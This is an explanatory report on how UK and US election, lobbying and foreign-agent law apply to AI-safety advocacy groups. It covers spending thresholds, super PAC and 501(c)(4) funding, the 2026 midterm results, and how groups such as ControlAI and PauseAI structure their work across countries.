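A charity that follows charity law is "unlikely to meet the purpose test" in most circumstances, according to the Electoral Commission's guidance, quoted in Withers' *Electoral Commission publishes new guidance for non-party campaigners*. Exceptions include the Quakers and the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, which have registered for past elections, according to Bond's *7 improvements to election campaigning rules for CSOs* (2019). A charity can support a policy on which the candidates happen to disagree. If it does so prominently just before polling day, voters may reasonably take its support as a recommendation of how to vote.

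An AI safety charity could ask every candidate for their views on superintelligence and publish all the answers without comment, but it could not tell voters to choose the candidates whose answers it agreed with.

### A pledge on superintelligence

Suppose a non-charitable company asks every candidate at a general election to sign a pledge to ban superintelligence. Four weeks before polling day, it publishes the signatories' names on a web page that urges people to vote for them. It emails the list to 50,000 UK supporters who signed up for its emails. It also buys online advertisements in ten English constituencies that each have several signatories. The advertisements ask people to "vote for a candidate who will ban superintelligence", without naming anyone.

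| Item | Cost | Amount that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time writing to candidates | £4,000 | £0 |
| Web page, including staff time | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Email to 50,000 subscribers | £1,500 | £0 |
| Staff time designing the advertisements | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Advertising space: £1,000 plus £200 VAT in each of ten constituencies | £12,000 | £12,000 |
| **Total** | **£20,500** | **£15,000** |

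The letters to candidates do not count because they do not go to the public, but any time spent preparing the names for publication is part of the cost of the web page. The emails do not count because the recipients chose to receive them. If the emails included a graphic for supporters to post on social media, the cost of making it would count. VAT counts even if the company can reclaim it.

The company must register, because £15,000 is above the £10,000 threshold. The web page, the design work and the first five constituencies cost £9,000, and the sixth would take the total to £10,200. Spending counts once the company is legally committed to it, so if the company books all ten constituencies in one contract, it must notify the Commission before signing. If it declares at that point that it will stay below the reporting thresholds, it does not have to file a spending return.

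If the company bought 50,000 strangers' addresses for £6,000, both that and the £1,500 cost of the mailing would count, bringing the total to £22,500. Even if the costs of the web page and emails were spread evenly over all 650 constituencies, about £20,900 of the total would fall in England, and the company would then have to report its spending and donations.

The company spends about £1,300 in each of the ten constituencies, a small fraction of the constituency limit but well above £700. If it used an advertisement to ask people to vote for one named signatory, it would probably commit an offence under the 1983 Act.

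### The same campaign at other times

Suppose polling day is 7 June 2029, so the regulated period began on 8 June 2028. If the company ran the campaign in mid-June 2028, asking people to vote for signatories "at the next general election", the £15,000 would still count, although nobody had yet called the election. The code applies the purpose test to the circumstances at the time of the activity, and these advertisements asked for votes from the start.

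A group can breach the rules without knowing when the election will be, but spending above the registration threshold is an offence only if those responsible knew, or should have known, that they would exceed it. This protection is weaker later in a Parliament. The next general election must take place by mid-August 2029, so from mid-August 2028 campaigners will know that a regulated period is running.

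The same advertisements in December 2026 would count towards the limits only if a general election followed within a year. But leaflets printed before the period and handed out during it count, so a group cannot avoid the limits by buying them early.

Most of ControlAI's present work would not count at either time, because the group does not ask anyone to vote a particular way in its statement for politicians or its tool for writing to MPs. An ongoing campaign that continues unchanged after an election is called is unlikely to meet the purpose test. ControlAI would have to change its campaign somewhat, though, because there are no MPs between dissolution and polling day. If people used the tool to write to candidates instead, and ControlAI published the replies, the campaign would begin to resemble the pledge.

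### The Representation of the People Bill

The government introduced the Representation of the People Bill on 12 February 2026, and the Commons passed it on 2 September. The Bill lowers the voting age to 16 and bases the amount a company may donate on its recent revenue. At the last Commons stage, MPs added a clause barring parties from accepting donations in cryptoassets (Hansard, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026). In late November, peers were still examining the Bill in committee and had not reached the political finance provisions (Picton and Hawley, *Loose ends*, 2026). By then the government had tabled almost 300 amendments. The Electoral Commission's chief executive told MPs that the time for training parties, candidates and volunteers in the new rules was "tight".

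The Bill's most immediate change for small AI groups concerns imprints, the notices that identify who is behind campaign material. Paid digital advertisements about parties or candidates already need one. The Bill would extend this requirement to unpaid posts by unregistered campaign groups, though not by individuals, according to the UK government's *Imprints* (2026). An imprint includes a postal address, so a volunteer chapter without an office might have to rent a post box or publish someone's home address.

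The Commission's maximum fine would also rise from £20,000 to £500,000, and the Commission would take over some enforcement against local campaigners from the police (Stanford, 2026, *The Government's Electoral Reform Proposals*). The Commission may be more willing than the police to pursue a group that spends £1,300 on a named candidate.

Two further proposals could affect these groups more. The Rycroft Review, an independent report on foreign money in British politics published in March 2026, called for a "year-round regime" of transparency about non-party campaigners' spending, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Revving up after Rycroft*. The pledge campaign might then have to report its costs even in a year without an election. The government has not confirmed whether it will adopt this. *Lord Doyle's amendment, After Clause 73* (UK Parliament) would extend the ban on political advertising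 on television and radio to online video and audio, though peers had not yet considered it. The pledge advertisements could not then run on YouTube, but a video about extinction would apparently still be allowed if it did not try to influence support for a party, politician or referendum.

Ministers consider the spending limits for parties and candidates too high and have separately asked the Commission to review them, according to Unlock Democracy's *Democracy campaigners warn of missed opportunities*. The request does not mention non-party campaigners, but their constituency limit is a percentage of the party limits. If Parliament cut the party limits by a quarter and kept the same formula, the constituency limit would fall to about £13,165.

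### Do the rules deter small campaigners?

Charities have complained about these rules since 2014. Lord Hodgson, who reviewed them for the government in 2016, recommended cutting the regulated period from twelve months to four and narrowing the definition of electoral campaigning (Charity Times, *Lobbying act review recommends shorter regulated period, narrower definition of campaigning*), but the period is still twelve months. In a survey described by Civic Space Watch, which monitors civic freedoms in Europe, 43% of respondents had changed their campaigns to avoid activity they thought the rules might cover. Many were still confused after reading the Commission's guidance and taking legal advice.

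People who find the rules troublesome were probably more likely to answer the survey, and the figure does not show how much campaigning was lost. Almost half of the respondents also said their relationships with funders affected their ability to campaign, so the Act is only one cause of caution. But the complaint about complexity is hard to dismiss, because the government's *Third Party Campaigning Review Summary of evidence* found at least eight organisations that had not known they had to register.

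The £15,000 pledge campaign in England would not have had to register under the 2014 rules, but it must under the lower threshold of 2022. Unions and charities warned of this effect in an open letter reported in Charity Times' *Elections Bill 'risks silencing the independent voice' of charities, leaders warn*. The paperwork is fairly light for a group that stays below the reporting threshold, and the larger cost is working out whether the rules apply. A £3,000 legal opinion on the £15,000 campaign, for example, would add a fifth to its cost.

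The limits also protect small groups from richer opponents. A British equivalent of Leading the Future, the super PAC that began with more than $100 million, could spend at most £762,130 across the UK on regulated campaigning before a general election, and the joint campaigning rules would stop it from avoiding the limit by co-ordinating several bodies. A group with ControlAI's budget could come much closer to matching that amount than to matching a super PAC's spending.

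A similar argument has begun about lobbying. Civil Society's *Lobbying register proposals could have 'chilling effect', charities warn* (2026) reports that the Ethics & Integrity Committee has proposed a public register of all organisations that lobby the government, possibly with a fee, and that the charity umbrella body NCVO has warned of a "chilling effect" on smaller charities. Such a register would probably affect ControlAI more often than election law does, because it would end the exemption for in-house staff who lobby ministers.

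## Taking part in US elections

Unlike UK law, US federal law does not limit how much non-party campaigners may spend independently of candidates. Jobs and Democracy PAC, a super PAC that backs Democrats who favour AI regulation, had spent $18.49 million this way by 1 December 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). US law instead controls who may spend, how closely they may work with candidates and what they must disclose. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces these rules, and the IRS applies tax limits as well.

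### What each body may do

The ban on election campaigning by charities also stops them from funding super PACs. A 501(c)(4) may spend on elections and fund super PACs, within the limit its tax status sets, but it may not give to federal candidates, because the ban on corporate gifts that Congress passed in 1907 also covers nonprofit corporations. States set their own rules for state offices, so Encode could give to a state candidate in Utah.

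| Activity | Charity | 501(c)(4) | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to a federal candidate | No | No | No |
| Give to a super PAC | No | Yes | Yes |
| Make independent expenditures | No | Yes, within the tax limit | Yes, without limit |
| Run an advertisement that names a candidate but does not ask for votes | Only if it does not favour or oppose the candidate | Yes | Yes |
| Name its donors publicly | No general duty | Only some who gave for election purposes | Everyone who gave more than $200 in a year |

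A 501(c)(4) that wants to give to federal candidates has to set up a conventional political action committee (PAC). The PAC may ask only the group's members, senior staff and their families for money, and each of them may give it up to $5,000 a year. Once established, it can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. A group with a few hundred members would gain influence slowly this way, and the large sums in AI politics have gone through super PACs instead.

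### Citizens United and SpeechNow

Two court decisions in 2010 made that possible. Citizens United, a conservative 501(c)(4), wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries, when federal law barred corporations from paying for broadcasts that named a candidate shortly before a vote. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the government may not stop corporations from spending independently on elections. The majority reasoned that money spent without a candidate's involvement does not corrupt the candidate. Eight of the nine justices nonetheless upheld the disclosure rules.

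Two months later, the federal appeals court in Washington decided *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission*. SpeechNow wanted to accept more than the $5,000 a year that a donor could then give to a political committee. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, donations that fund it cannot either, so they struck down the limit for groups that only spend independently. Those groups became known as super PACs.

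Both decisions depend on the claim that independent spending does not corrupt. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) disputes this, arguing that a super PAC can affect whether a new legislator supports a bill the PAC's donors oppose. Campaign Legal Center wants stricter rules on independence, fuller disclosure and, ultimately, an end to unlimited spending by corporations and billionaires.

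### Express advocacy and electioneering communications

Suppose Senator Smith votes against a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and a 501(c)(4) runs an advertisement telling viewers to "defeat Senator Smith". The advertisement is express advocacy. In 1976 the Supreme Court gave "vote for", "elect", "defeat" and "reject" as examples of such wording, and the FEC also counts messages that a reasonable person could read only as an appeal to vote for or against someone. The group's spending on the advertisement is an independent expenditure, unless the group coordinates it with a campaign.

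A second advertisement says that Smith voted to let companies build superintelligence and asks viewers to call her office to complain. It probably isn't express advocacy, but it is an electioneering communication if it runs on television in her state within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election in which she is a candidate. The term covers television and radio advertisements that name a federal candidate and can reach at least 50,000 people in the relevant state or district. In 2026 the 60-day period began on 4 September. A group that spends more than $10,000 a year on these advertisements must report them to the FEC.

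The same advertisement on YouTube is not an electioneering communication, because the definition excludes the internet. The group might therefore not have to file any report with the FEC, even if the IRS later counted the advertisement as election activity.

The FEC's *PUBLIC FIRST ACTION INC* lists Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), as a filer of electioneering communications, so the group has apparently paid for broadcasts naming candidates as well as funding super PACs.

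### Coordination with a campaign

If the group plans its advertisement with Smith's opponent, the cost counts as a contribution to the opponent, and a corporation may not make such a contribution in any amount. To decide whether the spending was coordinated, the FEC looks at what the advertisement says and how the group came to run it. Spending can count as coordinated if the candidate asked for the advertisement, helped decide its content or timing, or discussed the campaign's plans with the group in detail. It can also count if a shared consultant or a recent campaign employee passed those plans on.

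Groups may use anything a campaign has made public, so campaigns post on their own websites the messages and target audiences they would like outside groups to use. The FEC also advised in 2024 that a group may plan door-to-door canvassing with a campaign, which could suit AI groups with many volunteers and little money.

In the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, a super PAC called DREAM NYC supported Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act. Transformer reported that a government accountability group said the super PAC's ties to Bores's campaign raised concerns about potentially illegal coordination. It is unconfirmed whether any regulator has investigated.

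### What voters learn, and when

Outside groups must publicly report an independent expenditure of at least $10,000 within 48 hours. In the final 20 days of a campaign, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, as PaidForPolitics' *Late money* explains.

Donors' names take longer to become public. The last regular report that super PACs filed before the election of 3 November 2026 covered donations up to 14 October, and the next was due on 3 December. If a donor gave $1 million on 15 October, voters could see the resulting advertisements almost at once but would not learn the donor's name until a month after the vote. Political Wire's *Dark Money and Sly Tricks Were Everywhere* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that outside groups delayed visible moves until after 14 October to avoid detection.

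A 501(c)(4) that buys its own advertisements has to name only some of its donors. If it makes independent expenditures, it must name people who gave more than $200 to influence federal elections. If it pays for electioneering communications, it must name people who gave at least $1,000 specifically to fund them. Someone who gives $1 million for the group's general work stays anonymous. If the group then gives $1 million to a super PAC, the super PAC names the group as its donor. Federal law bans contributions made in someone else's name, but a general gift to an organisation that decides for itself how to spend the money is hard to challenge under that rule.

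A 501(c)(4)'s overall finances stay private until it files its annual tax return. In June 2026, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* examined Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) that had promised to spend $100 million promoting President Trump's AI agenda. Federal records showed no election spending by the group but could not show whether it had raised the $100 million. A group whose tax year is the calendar year does not have to file its 2026 return until May 2027, six months after the midterms.

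### A worked example of the section 527(f) tax

Under section 527(f) of the tax code, a 501(c)(4) pays a 21% tax on its election spending or its investment income, whichever is smaller. Money it gives to a super PAC counts as election spending.

Suppose a group holds an average of $15 million in government bonds during an election year, earns 4% ($600,000) and gives $8 million to a super PAC. The tax is based on the smaller figure, the investment income, so the group owes $126,000, about 1.6% of the grant. If it had given only $400,000, the tax would be based on the grant and would come to $84,000.

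The tax exists because political organisations pay tax on their investment income. Without it, donors could let election money earn tax-free interest in a 501(c)(4) until the campaign. A group can avoid the tax by asking donors who want to fund election work to give directly to the super PAC, but the super PAC would then have to disclose their names.

### How money moves through Public First Action

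Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action in late 2025. It funds a nonpartisan super PAC called Public First, a Democratic one called Jobs and Democracy, and a Republican one called Defending Our Values. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (July 2026) described the Democratic and Republican super PACs as having donated to candidates. Super PACs may not donate to candidates, so this spending was presumably on independent expenditures.

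Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by 30 June 2026, according to Axios. Its only publicly known institutional donor is the AI company Anthropic, which had given $20 million by then and added $20 million in July.

Anthropic stated the limits on how its gifts could be used more clearly over time. In February Anthropic (2026) said that the first gift would support public education and AI safeguards, but did not mention a restriction on election work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the gift as election money. By spring, Transformer was reporting that Anthropic had barred the group from using it to influence federal elections. In July Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence any federal, state or local election.

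Even with that restriction, the gifts can help the group's election work. They pay for education and lobbying that other donors would otherwise have to fund, so those donors can give to super PACs instead. They also make election work a smaller share of the group's total spending. If the group spent Anthropic's $40 million on education, it could spend about $38 million on elections and stay below the 49% that many advisers treat as the limit.

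The restriction also allows an estimate of how much election money came from unnamed donors. By spring 2026, Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Transformer concluded that this must have come from donors other than Anthropic, whom the group declined to name. In the second quarter, the group gave nearly $10 million more to a single super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Transformer's tracker shows that by 30 September the group had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $1 million to Public First. By the same reasoning, at least $16.4 million had come from unnamed donors.

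Public First Action therefore supplied about three-quarters of the $20.74 million that Jobs and Democracy raised. Another $4.05 million came from the nonpartisan super PAC, which had named individual donors. Transformer lists five Anthropic employees, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who together gave about $3.15 million of the $4.91 million that PAC raised. So money from Anthropic's staff went into elections, though the company's own money may not have.

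The nonpartisan super PAC made no independent expenditures itself. By the end of September, more than 90% of its spending had gone to its Democratic partner, so a donor who chose it to support both parties mainly paid for advertising about Democrats.

### The dispute over unnamed donors

Transformer's main criticism is that Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue while hiding the source of its own election money. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who openly gave $500,000 to the nonpartisan super PAC, replied that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

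Super PACs commonly receive money through nonprofits. Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that at least $26 million behind a cluster of Democratic super PACs in the midterms came through one nonprofit formed only weeks earlier. But a watchdog group has filed a federal complaint about that nonprofit, and showing that the practice is common does not answer the charge of hypocrisy.

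A better reply is that transparency about AI models helps outsiders find dangers, while transparency about donors helps voters judge who wants influence. Transformer accepts this difference, and someone could consistently want the first without the second. Donors who work in AI may also fear for their careers if they publicly fund candidates their employers oppose, although several AI company employees have given under their own names.

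Donors may prefer secrecy because public gifts can draw objections, as happened with Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network on the industry's side. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife openly gave it $25 million. Hashim and Irwin reported that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of the same size after OpenAI staff objected. Staff at an AI company could not have put similar pressure on an executive who gave through Public First Action, because they would not have known about the gift. Voters have good reason to object to anonymous giving because it shields donors from this kind of pressure.

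### Leading the Future

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national AI law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

Leading the Future, a super PAC, names its donors and funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that promotes industry-friendly federal rules. In Public First's network, money flows the other way, from the 501(c)(4) to the super PAC. Build American AI almost certainly has other donors who remain anonymous, according to Transformer, but it is not the network's main way of influencing elections. Leading the Future is therefore more open than Public First about who funds its election work.

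The network's openness about its funding has limits. Federal law bars government contractors such as the AI company Perplexity from election spending, but a separate entity called Perplex AI gave the network $100,000. OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms, although its president was among the network's largest donors.

Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By mid-October the network had spent $28.4 million on elections, and it ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. Much of the rest may have gone to Build American AI and running costs, or may have been promises like Brockman's second gift.

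### Guardrails Alliance

Guardrails Alliance launched in June 2026 as a $5 million super PAC backed by tech workers and unions (Constantin, *Guardrails Alliance*, 2026). By mid-October, the super PAC and a 501(c)(4) of the same name had together raised $11.7 million. How much each raised is unconfirmed, so it is unclear how much came from donors the public can identify.

Public First mostly tries to elect allies, while Guardrails mainly tries to defeat candidates the AI industry supports. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that the group targeted both Republicans and Democrats in competitive districts. Some Democrats warned that its attacks on members of their party could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI.

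*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) classes the group as populist because its supporters worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself. Extinction risk is not the group's main concern, but press totals for "AI safety" money usually include it, so they overstate how much donors gave because they fear extinction.

### What the groups spent in 2026

The published totals differ because they measure different things.

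| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Curi, mid-October | $48 million | Spending by safety groups and individual donors on races in both parties |
| Gage, 6 November | $44.4 million | Independent expenditures by safety and populist super PACs |
| Gage, 6 November | $27.9 million | Independent expenditures by pro-industry super PACs |
| Stan, 5 November | $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on both sides, in 68 seats |
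| Campaign Legal Center, September | More than $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits |

Curi's October figure is higher than Gage's November one, probably because Curi also counted individual donors. Campaign Legal Center's total is much larger because it counts money given, whether or not it was spent on elections. Campaign Legal Center also includes Anthropic in the industry's effort to elect friendly candidates, which is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that its gifts cannot pay for election work.

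By Gage's figures, the safety and populist groups outspent the industry by about $16 million. AI super PACs supplied less than 2% of all outside spending on the congressional primaries and general elections, which PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) puts at nearly $4 billion.

### Who won

The largest contest between the two networks was the New York primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. If all of Public First's money came from Jobs and Democracy, it made up about four-fifths of that super PAC's spending for the cycle.

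In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races that Gage says it chose. It spent the most, $4.8 million, on the South Carolina Senate race, where Democrat Annie Andrews beat Republican Darline Graham. Andrews had called her opponent "Data Center Darline", which suggests that local anger about data centres hurt Graham more than fear of superintelligence did.

Four Democrats backed by the Public First network won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047. Of the Republicans it backed, four lost and only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. In Florida's 25th District, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by the Leading the Future network, beat Republican Scott Singer, backed by Public First. All five candidates that Guardrails opposed in the general election lost, as did all six opposed by Tomorrow Together, another populist super PAC.

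### What the results can show about influence

A super PAC can easily raise its win rate by backing candidates in safe seats. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake's spokesman could still claim a success rate of about 92%. Leading the Future's wins also came mostly in safe seats.

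Guardrails' perfect record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Democrats won both the House and the Senate (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), and most of the populist groups' targets were Republicans. According to PaidForPolitics, WinSenate, a large Democratic super PAC, spent all of its general-election money on the winning side, while its Republican counterpart, SLF PAC, spent 3% of its money on the winning side. A group that opposed Republicans in close races for reasons unrelated to AI could have achieved much the same record. The Democrats' success does not explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom Guardrails opposed, but one race cannot support a general conclusion.

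The Public First network backed candidates with similar views on AI in both parties, which allows a rough comparison. The Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans lost, so party seems to have mattered more than the network's support. Ricketts's victory is not clear evidence that this support worked either, since Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent.

Primaries make it easier to separate the effect of money from that of party, because all the candidates usually belong to the same party. In New York, the side backing Bores spent almost twice as much as its opponents and lost. This may mean that Public First's money had little effect, or that Bores would have lost by more without it. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Bores, but the winner, Lasher, also supports AI regulation and has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

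Election results also don't measure the influence that many donors care about most. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving because he feared that industry money would frighten politicians into silence about AI. If safety money makes candidates more willing to speak, the effect will show in what they say and how they vote, including in races where neither side spent anything. Leading the Future itself spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, although his seat was probably safe and the network may simply have wanted a friendly relationship with him.

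Shaunna Thomas, Guardrails' executive director, said before the vote that the test was whether candidates who took industry money and opposed regulation would lose, and whether people would see this as a central reason for their defeat. The first part largely happened. On the second, an NBC exit poll cited by Gage found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. However, because the question combined the two subjects, it did not distinguish voters worried about electricity bills from those worried about extinction.

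The best evidence that a candidate can campaign on extinction risk comes from Michigan. In October the Democratic Senate nominee, Abdul El-Sayed, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and described the issue as "the existential crisis of our time". He beat his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, despite a pro-industry group's support for Rogers of about $1 million. El-Sayed's position evidently did not prevent him from winning, but it may not have helped him either, since it was such a strong year for Democrats.

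A federal law against superintelligence would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future pointed out when it urged safety groups to build a broader coalition. Public First funded a Republican super PAC partly to win those votes, but most of the Republicans it backed will not be in Congress.

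## Running one organisation across both countries

A ban on superintelligence would need the agreement of several governments, so groups that want one have to work in more than one country. A group can employ staff abroad, set up a foreign affiliate that it controls, or join a federation of independent bodies with a shared name. ControlAI started with something like staff abroad and has moved to something like a controlled affiliate, while PauseAI is a federation.

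| Arrangement | Control | Liability | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body with staff abroad | One board decides everything | A claim in either country threatens all its assets | One name, which opponents abroad can call foreign |
| Parent with a controlled affiliate | Strong, if the parent can appoint the affiliate's directors | Normally separate | Shared, and the parent's money attracts attention |
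| Federation | Weak: the centre can offer grants and advice, or withdraw the name | Separate | Shared, although nobody can make members behave alike |

If a British company employs a lobbyist in Washington who libels an AI executive, the executive can sue the company and put the money for its Westminster work at risk. If an American affiliate employs the lobbyist instead, the British company is normally not liable. American judges sometimes disregard this separation when the two organisations mix their money and ignore their own procedures. English judges rarely do, but the UK Supreme Court held in *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019) that a parent company can owe a duty of its own to people its subsidiary harms, for instance if it takes over managing the harmful activity.

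Tight control of an affiliate keeps a campaign's message consistent, but it also makes it easier to argue that the affiliate acts for a foreign body, which matters under American law.

### How ControlAI's two bodies are linked

ControlAI lobbied Congress before it had a US entity. Its British company, Secure Future Research Ltd, had its own federal lobbying registration by February 2024. The first financial year of the US entity, Control AI US Inc, began a year later, according to the German Lobbyregister. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Control AI* names three lobbyists, two of them former congressional staff, who worked on bills about deepfakes and AI fraud.

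Control AI US Inc registered under the Lobbying Disclosure Act as an employer of its own lobbyists, effective 1 July 2025. A second entry with the same date, which may be a filing mistake, lists it under the British company's registration with Andrea Miotti as the contact. A self-employed lobbyist has also represented Control AI US Inc since March 2026.

In 2025 the American body depended almost entirely on the British one, Secure Future Research, for funding. According to the German register, Secure Future Research's gift made up more than 90% of the gifts the American body received. That is far above the 20% at which a lobbying registrant generally has to name a foreign funder.

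The two bodies also share a leader, Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive. ControlAI lists its British and American staff as one team under him, while Connor Leahy directs the work in the US. The American body also works in Germany, where the Bundestag lobby register (2026) lists it as the only client of Amir Benjamin Balde, a freelance adviser who contacts members of parliament and ministry officials about superintelligence.

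Legal control of the American organisation depends on who can appoint and remove its directors. It shares leadership and money with the British company, which suggests that the British company controls it. But it is unconfirmed whether the British company can appoint and remove those directors, who sits on either board, and what written agreements exist between the two.

### PauseAI's federation

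PauseAI's Dutch foundation was formed after PauseAI UK Ltd and PauseAI US, although it looks like their parent organisation. According to an older version of PauseAI's legal page, the UK company dates from 28 December 2023, the US organisation from 24 January 2024 and the foundation from 13 February 2024. The foundation has three unpaid board members and plans to give "MicroGrants" to volunteers who organise events or produce content.

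The German chapter is less formal. The Bundestag lobby register (2026) lists it as a citizens' movement, with PauseAI email addresses but its own leadership. It had 101 members in August 2026, six people authorised to lobby, and no lobbying expenses for 2025. If it has no legal personality, the people who sign its contracts may have to pay its debts, as in an English unincorporated association.

A shared name can confuse donors. During a donation contest on the EA Forum, Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, had to explain that the entry was for her organisation alone because the forum's database had listed her under "PauseAI". At the time, she was setting up a charity and a 501(c)(4) called PauseAI US Action Fund, and an existing charity was receiving grants on her group's behalf. PauseAI US has since become a 501(c)(3), but the Action Fund's status is unconfirmed.

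National bodies in a federation can adapt to local law without asking permission. The disadvantage is that PauseAI's foundation in the Netherlands probably could not stop an American chapter from making a demand the foundation disagreed with. Licensing the name would give the foundation some power, since it could withdraw the licence, but it is unconfirmed whether PauseAI's national bodies have signed one.

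### Foreign nationals and US elections

US law bars foreign nationals from spending on any federal, state or local election, directly or indirectly, according to the FEC. The ban applies to any amount. Foreign nationals include organisations formed or based abroad as well as individuals, but green card holders are exempt, according to the National Law Review (2025). A British chief executive with a green card could therefore help plan candidate advertisements, but a British company still could not pay for them.

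Under a regulation in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), foreign nationals also may not "directly or indirectly participate" in an organisation's decisions about election activity. The ban applies even when all the money is American. The FEC says it extends to managing political committees, so a British chief executive without a green card could not help run an affiliate's super PAC.

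In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), foreign nationals living and working lawfully in the US challenged the ban on their election spending, and a federal court dismissed the case. The judges noted that the ban did not stop foreigners from arguing about issues, as opposed to candidates. According to the FEC, a knowing and willful breach can bring up to five years in prison and a civil penalty of up to twice the sum involved or a fixed amount, whichever is higher.

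The ban has little effect on ControlAI at present because the group describes its American work as strictly non-partisan. It would seriously constrain ControlAI if the group copied Public First Action.

### The Foreign Agents Registration Act

Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938, a "foreign principal" can be any organisation based abroad, including a British non-profit. Anyone who tries to influence American policy at a foreign principal's order or request, or under its direction or control, must register with the Department of Justice unless an exemption applies. Registered agents have to label their material, file copies of it and report their contacts and finances in detail.

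Senator Ted Cruz has asked the Justice Department to investigate GovAI, an AI policy research body, under FARA. His letter is reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). Cruz cited GovAI's conference in San Francisco, its comments on federal proposals and its meetings with policymakers, and called its American branch a "shell subsidiary" with a "virtual office". GovAI said it was aware of the request, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence on ‘onerous’ AI policy* (2024). It is unconfirmed whether the department investigated.

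Cruz's legal argument has two weaknesses. The letter calls GovAI the "principal of a foreign agent" and concludes that GovAI should register, but the duty to register falls on the agent. The letter also shortens the statutory definition of an agent, which makes foreign funding alone seem to be enough. In the full text, the funding clause describes the body giving the orders, so an American affiliate that takes British money but makes its own decisions is not an agent merely because of the money. Its employees' status is less certain, because they take orders from a foreign-funded body.

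By July 2026 GovAI had an American parent and a British subsidiary. Making the American organisation the parent, rather than the British one, reduces the risk of having to register under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) but does not remove it, because registration depends on who actually gives the instructions. A parent in Washington that did whatever its staff in London asked could still be a foreign agent.

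FARA exempts some lobbyists who register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (Saul Ewing, 2026). Agents of private foreign bodies can use this exemption unless a foreign government or political party is the principal beneficiary of their work. Venable's *From Low Priority to High Stakes* (2025) suggests it for people working with foreign non-profits and donors, because the Justice Department has narrowed its reading of another common exemption, which covers work that does not mainly serve a foreign interest. Control AI US's lobbying registration may therefore also exempt it from FARA, provided its filings cover its work for the British company. It is less clear whether the exemption extends to a large public advertising campaign.

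FARA enforcement has become less predictable. In February 2025 the attorney general limited criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage, but later advisory opinions narrowed some exemptions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach*. The new regulations proposed in the Department of Justice's *Amending and Clarifying Foreign Agents Registration Act Regulations* seemed to have stalled, and in May 2026 Saul Ewing thought changes were unlikely in the near term. According to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026), the department announced in August that it was considering a final rule with "many, but not all" of the proposals and wider exemptions for corporations and law firms, but gave no publication date.

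Even if FARA does not apply, opponents can easily attack a group for taking foreign money. Fox News reported that Senator Tom Cotton has asked for a FARA investigation of groups that oppose AI and data centres. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, complains that foreign-linked charities have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy. That figure appears to cover advocacy on all subjects, so it is weak evidence about AI groups, but a senator could easily make the same complaint about ControlAI's British gift.

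### Foreign influence and foreign money in the UK

The British Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which began in July 2025, is much narrower than FARA because it concerns foreign powers, such as governments and ruling parties. An American non-profit is not a foreign power, so Control AI US could direct the British company's entire campaign without either having to register.

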